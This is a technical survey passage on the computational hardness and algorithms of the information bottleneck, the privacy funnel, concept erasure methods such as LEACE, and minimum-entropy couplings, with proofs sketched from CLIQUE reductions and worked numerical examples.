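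Tishby and colleagues suggested starting with heavy compression and relaxing it gradually, using each solution as the starting point for the next. The number of distinct groups then grows in jumps. According to *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025), a group splits or a new one appears when the objective loses its upward curvature in some direction around the current solution. A new minimum can also appear elsewhere and suddenly become the global optimum, and a method that follows the old minimum may miss it.

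A later algorithm, from *Information Bottleneck Revisited* (2023), borrows a technique from optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to turn one probability distribution into another. It works with the constrained form directly, so the user can set a limit in bits without searching for the right trade-off parameter. *A Provably Convergent Information Bottleneck Solution via ADMM* (2021) and *Efficient and Provably Convergent Computation of Information Bottleneck* (2024) prove that their algorithms converge. This means that the calculation settles down, which is a weaker property than finding the best encoder. Bruno and Vaccaro note that the original algorithm and its later variants are only guaranteed to reach a local optimum.

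None of these methods is practical when X is an image and the table p(x,y) is unknown. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the usual substitute, the variational information bottleneck, which trains one neural network as the encoder and another to predict Y from T. It approximates two quantities that would take too much computation to calculate, and the approximations keep the result at or below the true value of I(Y;T) − βI(X;T). Training then increases an estimate of this lower bound, computed from a sample. A high value is evidence that the encoder is good, but it doesn't limit how much better another encoder might be.

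### The reduction from CLIQUE

Bruno and Vaccaro start from CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a graph G contains k points that are all joined to one another. (The search for 300 mutual friends in the first section is an example.) They translate G into a table p(x,y) for which the best value of I(Y;T) − ½I(X;T) is slightly higher if G contains k such points.

The translation first enlarges the graph G. Let m = k − 1, with k at least 4. For each edge of G, the translation adds m − 2 new points and joins them to one another and to both ends of the edge, forming a clique of m points. When k is 4, for example, each edge gets one new point and becomes a side of a triangle. Every edge of the extended graph lies in exactly one of these added cliques, and every clique with more than m points was already in G.

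The input X is a random edge of the extended graph together with a direction, with all possibilities equally likely. The target Y is one of the two ends of that edge, chosen by a fair coin. The price β is 1/2, so the cost of a posterior Q is

$$g(Q)=H(Y)-\tfrac12 H(X),$$

with both entropies calculated as if X were drawn from Q. A good encoder splits the edges into posteriors with a low average cost.

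Suppose a posterior is uniform over the edges of a clique of j points. Y is then equally likely to be any of the j points, and X any of the j(j − 1) directed edges, so the cost is

$$c_j=\log_2 j-\tfrac12\log_2\bigl(j(j-1)\bigr)=-\tfrac12\log_2\left(1-\frac1j\right).$$

This is 0.2925 bits for a triangle and 0.2075 for a clique of four. Larger cliques need fewer bits because they have more edges per point, so learning that X lies in the clique leaves a lot of uncertainty about the edge but relatively little about its endpoint.

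### Why no posterior beats the largest clique

The proof needs to show that no other posterior, however irregular, costs less than the uniform distribution on the largest clique. Let ω be the number of points in that clique, and let π be the distribution of Y when X is drawn from Q. Now compare Q with the distribution of two independent draws from π. A short calculation gives

$$2g(Q)=2H(\pi)-H(Q)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi\times\pi).$$

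Q gives all its probability to pairs of points joined by an edge. The relative entropy must therefore be at least −log₂ s, where s is the probability that two independent draws from π are joined by an edge. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that s is never more than 1 − 1/ω, whatever π is. Hence

$$g(Q)\ge-\tfrac12\log_2\left(1-\frac1\omega\right)=c_\omega.$$

Bruno and Vaccaro call this an entropic form of Turán's theorem, which limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a large clique. Turán's bound follows if Q is uniform over the directed edges. With n points and E edges, H(Q) is log₂ 2E and H(π) is at most log₂ n, so E is at most (1 − 1/ω)n²/2. Chao and Yu had already proved the inequality for distributions that give both directions of an edge the same probability. Bruno and Vaccaro report that they learned from ChatGPT that Chao and Yu's result and Motzkin and Straus's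 were relevant.

### Two encoders that separate the cases

The first encoder, T₀, maps X to the added clique that contains it. Each of its posteriors is uniform over a clique of m points, so its average cost is c_m. If G has no clique of k points, the largest clique in the extended graph has m points, so no posterior has a cost below c_m and T₀ is optimal. The construction adds these cliques so that the optimum is known in advance for every graph without a k-clique.

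If G does contain a k-clique K, a second encoder, T₁, does better. It behaves like T₀, except that when X is an edge of K, it outputs a special symbol with a small probability p, which Bruno and Vaccaro set to 1/(4m²). The posterior for the special symbol is uniform over the edges of K and has a value of only c_k. The other posteriors become slightly uneven, because each edge of K is a little less likely in its own added clique.

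The gain from the special symbol is proportional to p, while the loss from the unevenness is proportional to p², so the gain is larger when p is small. With N edges in G, T₁ beats T₀ by more than

$$\delta=\frac{1}{8Nm^4}\ \text{bits}.$$

In the smallest example, G is a single clique of four points. The extended graph has 10 points and 18 edges, so X has 36 possible values. T₀ scores 0.2358 bits, and T₁ with p = 1/36 scores 0.2366. If T₁ used the special symbol for every edge of K, it would score lower than T₀. Each of the six triangles would lose a side, leaving a path with a penalty of 0.5 bits, and the average penalty would rise from 0.29 to 0.40. T₁'s advantage therefore depends on choosing the symbol at random and only rarely.

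An algorithm that could tell whether the optimum is above or below the midpoint of the gap would decide whether G has a k-clique. The midpoint involves logarithms and is usually irrational, but the reduction can compute a fraction close enough to it. The table has a polynomial number of entries, each either 0 or the same simple fraction.

The constrained form needs one more step, because the limit R can't depend on whether the clique exists. Bruno and Vaccaro found a formula for I(X;T₁) in N and k alone, and set R just above its value. If there is no k-clique, IB(R) is below what T₁ would achieve, because T₀ is optimal when the weight on I(X;T) is 1/2.

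The proof also extends to every other fixed rational weight between 0 and 1 on the information kept about X. For a weight of 1/4, the new target reveals Y half the time and nothing otherwise. This halves the information any encoder keeps about the target, so the new objective is exactly half the old one for every encoder. For a weight of 3/4, the target reveals Y half the time and X the other half, which again makes the new objective half the old one. Bruno and Vaccaro use the same extended graph with a different target to prove that the privacy funnel is hard, which the next section covers.

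### How much approximation the proof excludes

The gap δ shrinks as the instance grows. In terms of the number of inputs |X|, Bruno and Vaccaro first show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always calculate L_{1/2} to within 1/(54|X|^{3/2}) bits or IB(R) to within 1/(144|X|^{3/2}). They then strengthen both results by adding many isolated edges to G. These edges cannot be part of a k-clique, but they make |X| large compared with k. For any fixed α > 0, the excluded errors become

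$$\frac{1}{36\,|X|^{1+\alpha}}\ \text{for } L_{1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{96\,|X|^{1+\alpha}}\ \text{for IB}(R).$$

For a table with 10,000 inputs, the second figure is at most about a millionth of a bit. Few applications need such precision, and the probabilities in a real dataset are rarely known well enough to justify it. The theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within 0.001 bits. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open whether errors of order 1/|X|, or even constant errors, are also hard to achieve. Their construction cannot prove hardness for errors of order 1/|X|, because its gap also shrinks with the square of the clique size, and CLIQUE is easy when that size is fixed.

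The result still separates the bottleneck from ordinary rate-distortion problems, which the methods in the section on random answers solve to within any error ε in time proportional to 1/ε. An algorithm for the bottleneck that ran in time polynomial in both the size of the table and 1/ε would solve CLIQUE in polynomial time when ε is set to 1/(96|X|^{1+α}), so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. The result doesn't rule out an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε but slows down much faster as ε shrinks.

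For deterministic encoders with a capped number of groups, the vertex cover reduction already rules out efficient approximation to within some constant error. For the bottleneck with random encoders, no comparable result is known, nor is any efficient algorithm with a useful guarantee for general tables. Bruno and Vaccaro suggest that finding such an algorithm may be the most important open problem.

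### Cases with an exact formula

For some relations between X and Y, the whole curve has a formula. In the table, h is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable, and R is at most H(X) when X is discrete.

| Relation between X and Y | IB(R) | An optimal encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Y is a function of X | the smaller of R and H(Y) | reports Y with probability R/H(Y), otherwise a blank (for R below H(Y)) |
| Y equals X, or a blank with probability δ | (1 − δ)R | any encoder with I(X;T) = R |
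| X is a fair coin, and Y is X flipped with probability a | 1 − h(a(1 − q) + q(1 − a)), where h(q) = 1 − R and q ≤ 1/2 | reports X flipped with probability q |
| X and Y are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ | −½ log₂(1 − ρ² + ρ²2^(−2R)) | adds Gaussian noise to X |

The first row covers any classification task in which each input has exactly one correct label. The formula holds because I(Y;T) can never exceed either R or H(Y), and the encoder in the table reaches whichever is smaller. But *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018), by Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, points out a problem for algorithms that use a fixed penalty per bit instead of a limit. The curve rises in a straight line and then stays flat. At any penalty between 0 and 1, the best encoder keeps all the information about Y, and at a penalty of exactly 1, all the points on the rising line are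 equally good. Varying the penalty therefore never singles out an encoder that keeps, say, half of H(Y). An algorithm for the constrained form can target that point directly.

*Bottleneck Problems* proves the second row, where Y is a copy of X that is erased with probability δ. The erasure is independent of X, so every encoder's output carries exactly 1 − δ times as much information about Y as about X, and all encoders that keep the same amount of information about X do equally well. This is also the worst case. For any table, an encoder can report X in full with probability R/H(X) and output a blank otherwise, which keeps the fraction R/H(X) of I(X;Y). When Y is an erased copy of X, no encoder can do better.

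The third row follows from a 1973 inequality by Wyner and Ziv, known as Mrs. Gerber's lemma. Suppose Y differs from X one time in ten, so I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits. An encoder limited to half a bit about X does best by reporting X with an 11% error rate, which keeps 0.303 bits about Y. Reporting X without error half the time and nothing otherwise would keep only 0.266 bits. *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight* (2023), by Benger, Asoodeh and Chen, extends this case to n equally likely values of X, with errors spread evenly over the other values. Symmetry removes the high-dimensional search, so the curve is the concave envelope of a function of one variable.

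Gaussian variables behave similarly. If ρ is 0.9, I(X;Y) is 1.20 bits, and an encoder that reveals 1 bit about X can keep 0.67 bits of that. When X and Y are vectors, the best encoder takes a few weighted sums of X's components and adds noise. Standard matrix calculations give the sums. For each sum, let λ be the fraction of its variance that Y leaves unexplained. The encoder includes the sum only when the penalty β is below 1 − λ. In an example that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy reproduce, the fractions are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the encoder uses one sum when β falls below 0.9, a second below 0.5, a third below 0.3 and a fourth below 0.1.

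The solved cases also include repeated versions of themselves. If (X, Y) consists of n independent copies of a simpler pair, *Bottleneck Problems* reports that encoding each copy separately is optimal. Solving the simpler pair's small table once is therefore enough, even though the full table may have a huge number of rows.

### Merging inputs with similar forecasts

Most of these formulas need an exact symmetry or a special distribution. A more widely applicable simplification is possible because many tasks have a huge number of inputs but few labels. *Bottleneck Problems* shows that T never needs more than |X| values to reach the exact optimum, and Benger and colleagues show that some tables need all |X|. For an approximate optimum, the required number depends on the labels instead.

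Hirche and Winter, in *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function*, merge inputs whose forecasts p(y|x) are nearly the same. They measure the distance between two forecasts by the largest difference in the probability of any event, and choose reference forecasts so that every possible forecast lies within ε of one of them. Each input x joins the group of a nearby reference forecast. If |Y| is the number of labels, at most

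$$N\le\left(\frac2\varepsilon\right)^{|Y|}$$

groups are necessary, however many inputs there are. Let X′ be the group that contains X.

To see that merging does little harm, suppose someone who knows only the group picks one of its members at random, in proportion to the members' original probabilities. The result is a substitute input with the same distribution as X and almost the same relation to Y, since all members of a group have similar forecasts. The joint distribution changes by at most 2ε. Any encoder designed for X can therefore run on the substitute, revealing the same number of bits about its input and keeping nearly as many about Y. With ε′ = 2ε, Hirche and Winter conclude that the curve for X′ is never above the curve for X, and lies below it by at most

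$$\varepsilon'\log_2|Y|+(1+\varepsilon')\,h\left(\frac{\varepsilon'}{1+\varepsilon'}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

For two labels and ε = 0.01, the bound allows 200², or 40,000, merged inputs, and the error is at most 0.16 bits, which is large given that Y has at most 1 bit of entropy. In fact, 50 merged inputs are enough, because a forecast for two labels is a single probability and 50 intervals of width 0.02 cover every possible value. For ten labels and the same ε, the error bound rises only to 0.21 bits, but the bound on the number of merged inputs rises to 200¹⁰, or about 10²³. No dataset has that many inputs, so the general bound gives no reduction.

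Real data may need far fewer groups than the worst case. If each input has exactly one label, as in the image collections MNIST and CIFAR, there are only |Y| different forecasts, and merging inputs with the same forecast causes no error. If *a* other inputs have conflicting labels, |Y| + *a* groups are enough. If every input has exactly k of the |Y| labels, the number of groups is the number of ways to choose k labels, which is 120 for ten labels and k = 3.

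### Few labels make approximation easy

For a fixed number of labels and a fixed error, these results imply a polynomial-time algorithm, though this is an inference made here, not a theorem from the papers. Merging requires only one pass through the table, and the merged table's size does not depend on |X|, so even an exhaustive search over its encoders takes constant time. That constant is impractically large, because an encoder for 40,000 merged inputs may have 1.6 billion entries, and the search would have to try combinations of values for all of them.

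The convex form of the problem leads to a much better algorithm. The encoder's answers are forecasts of Y, and the only obstacle was that there are infinitely many of them. A finite list is enough if every possible forecast is close to one on the list. If a value of T has the true forecast q and the encoder uses a listed forecast r instead, the average loss over the inputs that lead to this value rises by exactly KL(q‖r).

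To build the list for d labels, choose a whole number K and include every forecast whose probabilities are positive multiples of 1/(K + d). For any q, give label y the whole part of Kq(y), plus one, as its number of units, and distribute any leftover units arbitrarily. The resulting forecast satisfies r(y) ≥ Kq(y)/(K + d) for every label, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|r)\le\log_2\left(1+\frac dK\right).$$

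With two labels, K = 288 keeps this error below 0.01 bits, and the list has 289 forecasts. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can then find an encoder within another 0.01 bits of the best one for the list. This takes at most about 820 steps, by the bound in the section on random answers. For 1,000 inputs, each step goes through 289,000 table entries, so a computer finishes in seconds. Because the forecasts stay fixed and the problem stays convex, this method has a guarantee that the iteration of Tishby and colleagues lacks.

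With ten labels, the same accuracy needs K = 1,438 and a list of about 7 × 10²² forecasts. The running time is still proportional to the number of inputs, but the constant factor is too large for the calculation to be practical. Allowing an error of 0.1 bits shortens the list, but it still has more than 10¹³ forecasts.

The inference is consistent with the hardness proof because Bruno and Vaccaro's tables have one label for every point of the extended graph, so the number of labels grows with the instance. The length of the list grows exponentially with the number of labels, but it is polynomial when that number is fixed, even if the error shrinks like 1/|X|². Unless P = NP, a proof that such small errors are hard to achieve must therefore use tables with a growing number of labels. It is still unknown whether the problem is hard when the target has many labels and the error stays fixed as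 the table grows.

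## How hard is it to keep useful information while hiding a secret?

Reversing the aims of the information bottleneck gives a privacy problem. Suppose X is a viewer's film ratings, which a recommendation service needs, and Y is the viewer's political opinion, which is correlated with the ratings. The viewer wants to release a distorted version T that is informative about X but reveals as little as possible about Y. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, called this problem the privacy funnel:

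$$\mathrm{PF}(r)=\min_{p(t|x)} I(Y;T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;T)\ge r.$$

The problem is not convex, because averaging two encoders that meet the minimum on I(X;T) can produce one that does not. The minimum on I(Y;T) in the first section has the same effect.

In the four-input table from the first section, P(Y=1|x) is 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. The grouping {1,2}, {3,4} predicted Y best with 1 bit about X, so it is now one of the worst choices, leaking 0.714 bits about Y. The grouping {1,4}, {2,3} also reveals 1 bit about X but leaks nothing, because Y = 1 has probability 1/2 in both groups. If T must reveal 1.5 bits about X, the best grouping is {1,4}, {2}, {3}, which leaks 0.266 bits.

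### A lower limit on the leak

For every encoder,

$$I(Y;T)\ge I(X;T)-H(X|Y).$$

The proof starts from the identity I(X;T) = I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y), which holds because T depends on Y only through X. The last term is H(X|Y) − H(X|Y,T), which is at most H(X|Y). Equality holds exactly when H(X|Y,T) = 0, meaning that someone who knows both the secret and the output can work out X.

*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) combines this lower limit with an upper one. The previous section's encoder, which either reports X in full or outputs a blank, leaks r·I(X;Y)/H(X) bits when it reveals r bits about X, so PF(r) is at most that amount. PF(r) equals the lower limit for some tables and the upper limit for others.

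In the four-input table, H(X|Y) is 1.234 bits. The grouping {1,4}, {2}, {3} reveals 1.5 bits about X and reaches the lower limit, because 1.5 − 1.234 = 0.266. Inputs 1 and 4 can share an output because Y is always 0 for one and always 1 for the other, so Y distinguishes them. No other two inputs can share an output without breaking the equality condition, so any encoder that reaches the limit must reveal at least 1.5 bits about X. In general, the minimum an encoder must reveal about X to reach the limit depends on which inputs can share an output, and Bruno and Vaccaro's hardness result rests on the difficulty of finding this minimum.

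### The reduction from CLIQUE

Bruno and Vaccaro keep the extended graph and the two encoders from their bottleneck proof and change only Y. X is again a directed edge of the extended graph, chosen uniformly from M possibilities. Two directed edges are compatible if all their endpoints lie in one clique. For each incompatible pair, Y has a value meaning that X is one of the two edges. When X = x, Y takes each of these values that involves x with probability 1/M, and otherwise identifies x exactly.

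Someone who sees Y therefore either knows X or has narrowed it down to two incompatible edges. If T narrows X down to a single clique, only one of those two edges is possible, so Y and T together determine X. An encoder therefore reaches the lower limit if each of its outputs narrows X down to one clique. Larger cliques contain more edges, so an encoder that uses them can reach the limit while revealing less about X.

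Let G be the original graph, with N edges, and let k be the size of the clique in question. The encoder T₀ outputs the added clique of k − 1 points that contains X, and reaches the limit with log₂ N bits about X. If G has a clique of k points, T₁ reaches the same limit with at least 3/(4M) fewer bits. In the smallest example, where G is a clique of four points, T₀ carries 2.585 bits about X and T₁ carries 2.546.

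If G has no such clique, the proof must also exclude encoders that almost reach the limit. An encoder's excess over the limit is H(X|Y,T). When an output leaves the posterior Q over the edges, this uncertainty is B(Q)/M, where

$$B(Q)=\sum_{\{x,x'\}}\bigl(Q(x)+Q(x')\bigr)\,h\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{Q(x)+Q(x')}\right)$$

and the sum is over all incompatible pairs. Now take an incompatible pair in which both edges have positive probability, and shift probability from one to the other. H(Q) − B(Q) is convex in the amount shifted, so moving everything to one of the two edges does not lower it. Repeating this step leaves a posterior confined to one clique, where B is zero and the entropy is at most log₂((k−1)(k−2)). Hence B(Q) ≥ H(Q) − log₂((k−1)(k−2)) for every posterior. Averaging over the outputs gives an excess of at least

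$$\frac{\log_2 N-I(X;T)}{M}.$$

Bruno and Vaccaro set r slightly below log₂ N. If the graph G has a k-clique, choosing at random between T₀ and T₁ gives PF(r) = r − H(X|Y). If not, PF(r) is at least 5/(8M²) bits higher than that. A fast algorithm for the privacy funnel would therefore solve CLIQUE quickly.

So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute PF(r) to within 1/(4|X|²) bits. For 10,000 inputs this is 2.5 billionths of a bit, an even smaller error than in the bottleneck theorem. Padding the graph with isolated edges strengthened that theorem but does not help here, because the gap already depends only on M. It is not known whether computing PF(r) to within a larger error, such as a constant, is also hard. In the hard instances, the encoders also leak more than one bit about Y, so the theorem does not show how hard it is to find encoders that leak little or nothing.

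The version with a multiplier minimises I(Y;T) − βI(X;T). Bruno and Vaccaro prove that it is NP-hard for every fixed rational β between 0 and 1. When β ≥ 1, the problem is trivial because releasing everything, T = X, is optimal. Each bit released about X then lowers the objective by at least as much as the bit it could leak about Y raises it. Formally, the objective is at least (1 − β)I(X;T) − H(X|Y). This bound is smallest when I(X;T) is as large as possible, and T = X attains that smallest value.

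### Merging algorithms

Makhdoumi and colleagues adapt the greedy merging of the agglomerative information bottleneck. At each step, their algorithm makes the merger that reduces the leak most while keeping I(X;T) at r or above. They point out that these choices may not lead to the best encoder overall. They did not reuse the iterative bottleneck algorithm because it might settle at either a minimum of its objective, which suits the bottleneck, or a maximum, which suits the funnel.

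Ding and Sadeghi (2019), in *A Submodularity-based Agglomerative Clustering Algorithm for the Privacy Funnel*, merge whole sets of outputs at once. They show that, for a given multiplier λ, the best set W to merge minimises (1 − λ)f(W) − g(W), where f and g are submodular, a property similar to diminishing returns. Existing algorithms find a local minimum of such a difference in polynomial time. On a heart disease dataset, pairwise merging took more than 100 steps to reduce 197 values to 90, while their method took a few steps and generally leaked less for the same amount of useful information.

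Neither method limits how far its result may be from the optimum, and both consider only deterministic encoders.

### Zero leakage

Even a small leak can be useful to someone who wants to guess the secret. A leak of 0.01 bits about a fair yes-or-no secret can raise the share of correct guesses from 50% to about 56%. Makhdoumi and colleagues proved a general limit for costs between −L and L. With the leak in bits, an observer can lower the average cost of a guess by at most

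$$2\sqrt2\,L\sqrt{I(Y;T)\ln 2}.$$

Because of the square root, halving the advantage that this limit allows requires a leak four times smaller.

One can instead demand that T be independent of Y, which is called perfect privacy. If output t leaves the posterior q_t over the inputs, independence means that

$$\sum_x q_t(x)\,p(y|x)=p(y)\quad\text{for every }y\text{ and every }t.$$

These equations are linear, so the permitted posteriors form a region with flat sides. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, use this to turn the search for the most informative T into a linear program. Entropy is concave, so only the region's corners matter. If the corners are q₁, q₂ and so on, the program chooses weights w_i ≥ 0 to

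$$\text{minimise }\sum_i w_i H(q_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i q_i=p_X,$$

where p_X is the distribution of X. The minimum is H(X|T), and some optimal encoder has at most |X| outputs. An encoder that reveals anything at all exists exactly when the forecasts p(y|x) are linearly dependent, which is always the case if X has more values than Y.

Solving a linear program takes time polynomial in its size, but this one may be very large. Let ρ be the rank of the table of forecasts, which is at most the number of values of the secret Y. Each corner has at most ρ non-zero entries, so there are at most $\binom{|X|}{\rho}$ corners. For 1,000 inputs, this upper bound is 499,500 with a yes-or-no secret and about 2.6 × 10²³ with a ten-valued one. The method therefore takes polynomial time when the secret has a fixed number of values, though the exponent grows with that number.

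Rassouli and Gündüz's example has a yes-or-no secret and four inputs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The secret is "yes" with probability 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, or 0.4625 overall. Each corner mixes one input below this average with one above it, which gives four corners. For example, putting 0.675 on the first input and 0.325 on the second brings the average to 0.4625. The optimal encoder uses three corners with weights 0.698, 0.154 and 0.148. It reveals 0.915 of the 1.75 bits in X and nothing about Y. (The paper gives 0.9063 bits, but its own weights and entropies yield 0.915.)

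*Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (2026) allows a little leakage in the same example and reports about 0.9109 bits as an improvement on perfect privacy. Given the correction above, 0.9109 bits is not the best possible, because allowing leakage cannot lower the true optimum.

For the four-input table at the start of this section, the linear program finds a solution that reveals 1.008 bits about X with zero leakage. The merging algorithms cannot find this solution because they produce only deterministic encoders, and any deterministic encoder that reveals more than 1 bit about X must reveal at least 1.5 bits and leak at least 0.266 bits.

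Other measures of usefulness also lead to linear programs over the same corners. Rassouli and Gündüz cover mean squared error and probability of error. In their example, seeing T lowers the error rate for guessing X from 50% to 28%. *Optimal Utility-Privacy Trade-off with Total Variation Distance as a Privacy Measure* (2018) extends the method to leaks measured by how much the secret's probabilities change. This measure is a sum of absolute changes, which is linear once the sign of each change is fixed.

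The number of corners grows very quickly with the number of secrets. *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy* (2019) uses the same procedure to release information about a dataset while keeping T independent of each record. With 20 yes-or-no records, the dataset has about a million possible values and each corner can have up to 21 non-zero entries, so the bound on the number of corners exceeds 10¹⁰⁶.

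For some data, an encoder can hide the secret completely only by revealing nothing about the useful data either. Rassouli and Gündüz prove this for correlated Gaussian variables X (the useful data) and Y (the secret) when the encoder sees only X. If the encoder also sees Y, it can subtract the part of X that Y predicts and release the rest.

### Erasing a concept

In machine learning, concept erasure means removing a property such as gender from the vectors a neural network uses to represent words or texts, while keeping as much other information as possible. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) study the case where each input X belongs to exactly one group Y, so X determines Y. In this case, the lower limit on the leak implies that an encoder that leaks nothing about Y can reveal at most H(X|Y) bits about X.

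They reach this maximum when all groups have the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order. Suppose four inputs are equally likely, with 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other. If inputs 1 and 3 get the output "a" and inputs 2 and 4 get "b", the output reveals 1 bit about X and nothing about the group.

For groups with different probabilities, Chowdhury and colleagues choose a common output distribution and link each group to it with a minimum-entropy coupling (see next section). This method guarantees zero leakage but may lose information about X. They state that the maximum H(X|Y) cannot be reached in this case, and that finding the best common distribution is an open problem.

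A random encoder can always reach the maximum. This follows from an earlier theorem by Rassouli and Gündüz, and a simple construction shows how. For each group, the construction divides a line of length 1 into segments whose lengths are the probabilities of the inputs within that group. It then cuts the line into pieces at every point where a segment of any group ends. Given an input, the encoder picks a random point in that input's segment and outputs the piece that contains that point.

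Suppose two equally common groups have probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25). The cuts fall at 0.5 and 0.75, giving pieces of length 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The outputs have these probabilities in both groups, so they reveal nothing about the group. The output and the group together determine the input, so the encoder reveals H(X|Y), or 0.906 bits. Using either group's own probabilities as the common distribution, as Chowdhury and colleagues often do, would give at most 0.656 bits. The construction uses at most |X| outputs and takes little more time than sorting the cuts.

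Perfect erasure is easy when the data determine the concept and the distribution is known. But the number of bits retained is a poor measure of usefulness, because it does not depend on which inputs share an output. An encoder could give an experienced woman's CV and an inexperienced man's CV the same output and still retain as many bits as perfect erasure allows.

The guarantee also requires the exact distribution of the vectors in each group. Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate these distributions from samples when they tested their method on word vectors and on GPT-4 embeddings of online comments. They measured the remaining leak by training a classifier to predict the concept, which gives only a lower bound on the true leak. Their method leaked less than the alternatives and preserved about as much information as the other non-linear methods.

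### Hiding a concept from linear predictors only

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, set a weaker requirement, that no linear predictor of the concept, b + Wx, beat a constant guess when the loss is convex in the prediction. They prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean vector, or equivalently when no coordinate of x covaries with the concept. Equal means are sufficient because a convex loss, averaged over a group, is at least the loss at the group's mean, so when all the means are the same, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess.

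The best edit then has a closed formula. For a yes-or-no concept, let μ be the mean vector, Σ the covariance matrix (assumed invertible) and c the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the concept. The edited vector is

$$r(x)=x-\frac{c^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}c}\,c.$$

The fraction is proportional to the least-squares linear prediction of the concept from x. Subtracting this multiple of c from x makes every coordinate's covariance with the concept zero. Among all affine edits (matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that do so, this one changes the vectors least in mean square, whichever inner product defines their length. For vectors with d coordinates, most of the computation is inverting a d × d matrix, which takes about d³ steps.

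LEACE is easy to compute because it replaces the funnel's limit on I(Y;T) with zero covariance, which is a linear condition on the edit. It also minimizes the mean squared change, a convex quadratic function, in place of the funnel's floor on I(X;T), which makes the set of allowed solutions non-convex. But zero covariance does not limit I(Y;T), so a non-linear predictor may recover the concept completely.

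For example, suppose the data has one coordinate and two equally large groups. The coordinate is always 0 in the first group, and in the second it is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both groups have mean 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But checking whether the coordinate is 0 always identifies the group, so T leaks the full bit.

The guarantee excludes even some simple linear rules. In this example, assigning every value below −0.5 to the second group and the rest to the first is right 87.5% of the time. The theorem applies only to convex losses, and counting wrong answers is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%, but in this example a random member of the second group ranks above a random member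 of the first only 25% of the time.

These gaps matter inside a neural network because its later layers are non-linear and may reconstruct the concept. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They cite empirical evidence that networks often encode features in linear subspaces, which suggests that linear erasure may be enough in practice, but LEACE does not guarantee this. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, LEACE preserved much of the original information but leaked a lot about the concept.

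Later methods change either what the edit preserves or what it removes. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's covariance condition and adds another. The edit must also leave the covariance between the vectors and a task label unchanged, so that removing gender, for example, does not remove what a linear predictor needs for the task. SPLINCE still hides the concept only from linear predictors. Distributional erasure methods instead aim to make the edited vectors fully independent of the concept, as in perfect privacy.

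## How hard is it to find the least random way to link given distributions?

Suppose we know the probabilities of two variables but not how they are related. A coupling is any joint distribution that gives each variable its known probabilities. For a fair coin and a fair die, the two are independent in one coupling, while in another heads always occurs with 1, 2 or 3 and tails with 4, 5 or 6. The independent coupling has an entropy of 3.58 bits, and the other has 2.58 because the die determines the coin. A minimum-entropy coupling is one with the lowest possible entropy.

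The coupling cannot change H(X) or H(Y), and H(X,Y) equals H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y), so minimising the joint entropy is the same as maximising I(X;Y). The concept erasure method in the previous section uses minimum-entropy couplings for this reason.

A sender can also use a coupling to hide a message in ordinary-looking text (Compton, Katz and colleagues, 2023, *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier*). A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the encrypted message also has a known distribution. If the sender chooses words according to a coupling of the two distributions, the text has exactly the statistics of the model's normal output. A minimum-entropy coupling makes each word carry as much information about the message as possible.

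### The least noise behind a random function

A random rule is equivalent to a deterministic function Y = f(X,E), where the noise E is independent of X (see the section on random answers). The strong functional representation lemma limits H(Y|E) but not H(E), the entropy of the noise. Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro (2019), in *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications*, argue that H(E) also matters because producing randomness takes resources. Knuth and Yao proved that generating E takes at least H(E) fair coin flips on average, and that the best method takes at most H(E) + 2.

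Finding the E with the least entropy is a coupling problem. For each x, f(x,E) must have the distribution P(Y|X=x). The same E is used for every x, so the variables f(1,E), f(2,E) and so on together form a coupling of these conditional distributions. Since E determines all of them, H(E) is at least the entropy of this coupling. Conversely, given any coupling (U₁, U₂, …), one can let E be the whole list and set f(x,E) = U_x. The least possible H(E) therefore equals the entropy of the minimum-entropy coupling, as *Entropic Causal Inference* (Kocaoglu, Dimakis and colleagues, 2016) proved.

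For example, suppose Y is a fair coin toss when X = 1 and the roll of a five-sided die when X = 2, where the die's faces have probabilities 3/12, 3/12, 2/12, 2/12 and 2/12. One roll of this die can serve as the noise E in both cases. When X = 2, the function outputs the face. When X = 1, it outputs heads for the first two faces and tails for the other three. H(E) is then 2.29 bits, the entropy of the die. If both values of X are equally likely, H(Y|X) is only 1.65 bits, but H(E) can't be lower than 2.29 bits because E alone determines the die roll when X = 2.

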